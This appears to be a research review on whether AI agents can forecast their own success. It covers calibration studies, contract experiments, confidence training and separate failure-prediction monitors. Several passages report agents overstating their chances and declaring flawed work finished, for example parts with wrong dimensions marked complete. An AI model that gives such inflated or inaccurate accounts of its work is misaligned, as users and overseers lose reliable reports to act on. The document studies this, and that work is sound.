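Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time, but after finishing its solutions it estimated their chance of success at 77% on average. Before starting, it estimated 99% on average, so its forecasts could differ very little between easy and hard tasks.

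All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the solution than before starting the work, but with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution leads the model to give less weight to what makes the task difficult. In one case, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. After reading a tidy but wrong solution, it raised its estimate to 82%.

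The estimates fell during the work, with Claude's average dropping from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. The drop was of little use for predicting the outcome, because confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the agent went on to succeed. Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. The Sonnet models in the earlier study became more confident as they worked, but they were rating their own progress, whereas in this study a second copy of the model read a record of the agent's work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that signals of uncertainty partway through a long task were of limited use for predicting failure.

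Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review. One failed solution was a one-line change that told a program to fetch an extra piece of data. In an ordinary review, a model gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting review found that a later part of the program would drop the data, and gave the change a 25% chance.

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for solutions that worked and solutions that failed, so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for the failures, which would be an improvement, but the samples were too small to confirm it. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

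A user with a record of a model's past results could have made better forecasts than the model did by predicting its average success rate for every task. This would have given Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Across the table's three conditions, the models' own best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 respectively. On the easier command-line test, GLM-5.2's forecasts scored 0.21, while its average success rate would have scored 0.20 or less.

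Asking several models would not have helped much either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

An agent can judge its success better after the work if it has to measure the result. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked four models to write programs that build mechanical parts, such as a plate with holes in given positions. When the models wrote the program in one go, they declared the part finished in 98% of attempts, but only 64% of those parts met the specification. Some failures were obvious because the program crashed or produced an impossible shape. In 14.1% of attempts, though, the model declared a part finished that looked sound but had an error such as a wrong dimension.

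In another condition, the models could not declare a part finished until they had seen measurements of its final version. The measurements came without a pass or fail verdict, so the models still had to compare them with the specification. Under this rule, 96% of the parts they declared finished were right, and hidden failures fell to 5 in 156 attempts (3.2%). The same measurements helped much less when measuring the final version was optional, with 14 hidden failures in 156 attempts. The models could evidently have found many of these mistakes if they had measured the final version.

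### When a wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision

Suppose a job earns $1 if the agent succeeds and costs $1 if it fails. With a probability of success p, the expected profit is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

Accepting the job is therefore right if p is above 50%. Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished solutions a 77% chance of success, which makes a job like this seem worth $0.54 on average. Its true success rate was 22%, so the job would lose $0.56 on average. Before starting, Gemini forecast a 99% chance of success, which would make the job seem worth $0.98.

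The harm from overconfidence depends on the stakes. If success earns G and failure costs L, accepting is right when the probability of success is above L/(G + L). If failure costs three times what success earns, because somebody has to undo the damage, the threshold is 75%. A user who believes the chance of success is 77% when it is actually 22% will accept, expecting to make $0.08 for each $1 that success would earn, but will lose $2.12 on average. If success earns nine times what failure costs, perhaps because an automatic test catches every failure, the threshold is only 10%. The overconfidence then does no harm, because the user should accept at either 77% or 22%.

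Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and then learned the result. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would break even, as would declining every one. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would have earned $0.50 per contract on average.

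The models chose almost rationally given their own estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined the rest. The thresholds implied that all the models were risk-averse, turning down some contracts that they expected to be slightly profitable. Their decisions were still poor because they overestimated their chances of success.

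This consistency is weaker evidence of good judgement than it may seem. The models had to write their estimate and then their decision on the same line, so a model may have picked the decision that fitted the number it had just written. The researchers also worked out each model's threshold from its decisions, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it would have acted on its estimate without being asked for one. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to decide more carefully will not help much if its forecasts stay the same.

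### Learning from earlier contracts

The nine contracts also tested whether models can learn from their own results. The model could still read the earlier contracts, programs and outcomes, and it had instructions to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. People's calibration can improve quite quickly with this kind of scored feedback.

Only some models learned from experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and still earned almost nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also came to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Even after failing half the tasks, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

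The successful models mostly became more cautious and hardly improved at telling good contracts from bad ones. Caution alone can raise profits. If each fulfilled contract earns $1 and each failure loses $1, a model that accepts ten contracts and can fulfil five of them earns nothing. If it accepts only the five it is most confident about and can fulfil four of those, it earns $3, even though its ranking of the contracts hasn't changed.

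The experiment cannot show whether the models learned anything specific to themselves. To make the contracts comparable, the researchers chose tasks that every model in the main group could solve and tasks that none could. A model could therefore have decided perfectly by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general. Anything a model learned from the record also lasts only as long as the record stays in the text.

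### Better work or better forecasts

Developers could reduce overconfidence by making models more competent or by teaching them to forecast. The command-line study compared Qwen3.5-9B with Tmax-9B, a version of the same model with further training for command-line work. On the easier test, the training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average forecast by about 3, so overconfidence fell from 38 points to 22. Most of this reduction came from the higher success rate, as it did for the students who learned Oskamp's rules for reading personality profiles.

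More competent models don't necessarily predict their own success better, as the flat trends among the Llama and GPT models show. Hathidara (2026) tried to improve the forecasts directly in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* At every step of a task, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, stated how confident it was that it would eventually succeed. After the task ended, the training rewarded each statement with 1 minus its Brier score, so the average reward was highest when the agent stated its true chance of success. If that chance is 22%, stating 22% gives an average reward of 0.83, while stating 77% gives 0.53.

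Hathidara tried four variants of this reward in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out through text. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the area under the ROC curve for confidence in the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent succeeded on about 20% of the tasks both before and after training, so these improvements did not come from greater competence.

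Hathidara notes that much of the gain in calibration came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts tend to have more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% before training to between 8% and 16% after. An agent can achieve most of that improvement by lowering its confidence in every case.

Hathidara separated two possible explanations for the better discrimination. The agent might have learned which tasks it tends to fail, or it might have learned to tell which of several attempts at the same task was going wrong. In ALFWorld, the agent recognised hard tasks sooner, often at its first step, but was no better at telling good attempts at a task from bad ones. In a second set of text-based tasks, it did get better at telling them apart early in an attempt.

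Knowing which tasks the agent tends to fail helps a user decide what to delegate, while knowing that an attempt is going wrong helps them decide whether to stop it and start again. Researchers can confuse the two kinds of foresight because a predictor can score well across many tasks just by recognising the hard ones, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out.

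A separate model can also forecast whether an agent will fail. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the recorded outcomes of 4,867 programming tasks to predict failure from an agent's last three actions. Their main monitor averaged the forecasts of five such models. They applied it to work by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and compared it with larger models that read the same actions without special training. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for attempts that had cost similar amounts so far.

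| Who made the forecast | GPT-5.6 Luna's work | Claude Sonnet 4.6's work |
|---|---|---|
| Trained small models | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| The same model that did the work | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Strongest model from the same developer | 0.63 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.75 (Claude Opus 5) |

On GPT-5.6 Luna's work, the small models predicted failure about as well as Luna itself and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Before training on recorded outcomes, a single small model scored 0.49, no better than chance, so its ability to predict failure came from that training. The training data came from GPT models, which may be why the monitor did less well on Claude's work. Claude Opus 5 made by far the best forecasts on that work without any such training, so a more capable model can also be a better forecaster.

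None of these forecasts was good enough to catch most failures cheaply. Liang and colleagues used the small models to stop Luna's attempts early. This kept 99% of the successful attempts but stopped only 5% of the failing ones, and it cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. Opus 5 stopped 32% of Sonnet's failing attempts, but its checks cost more than they saved, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.
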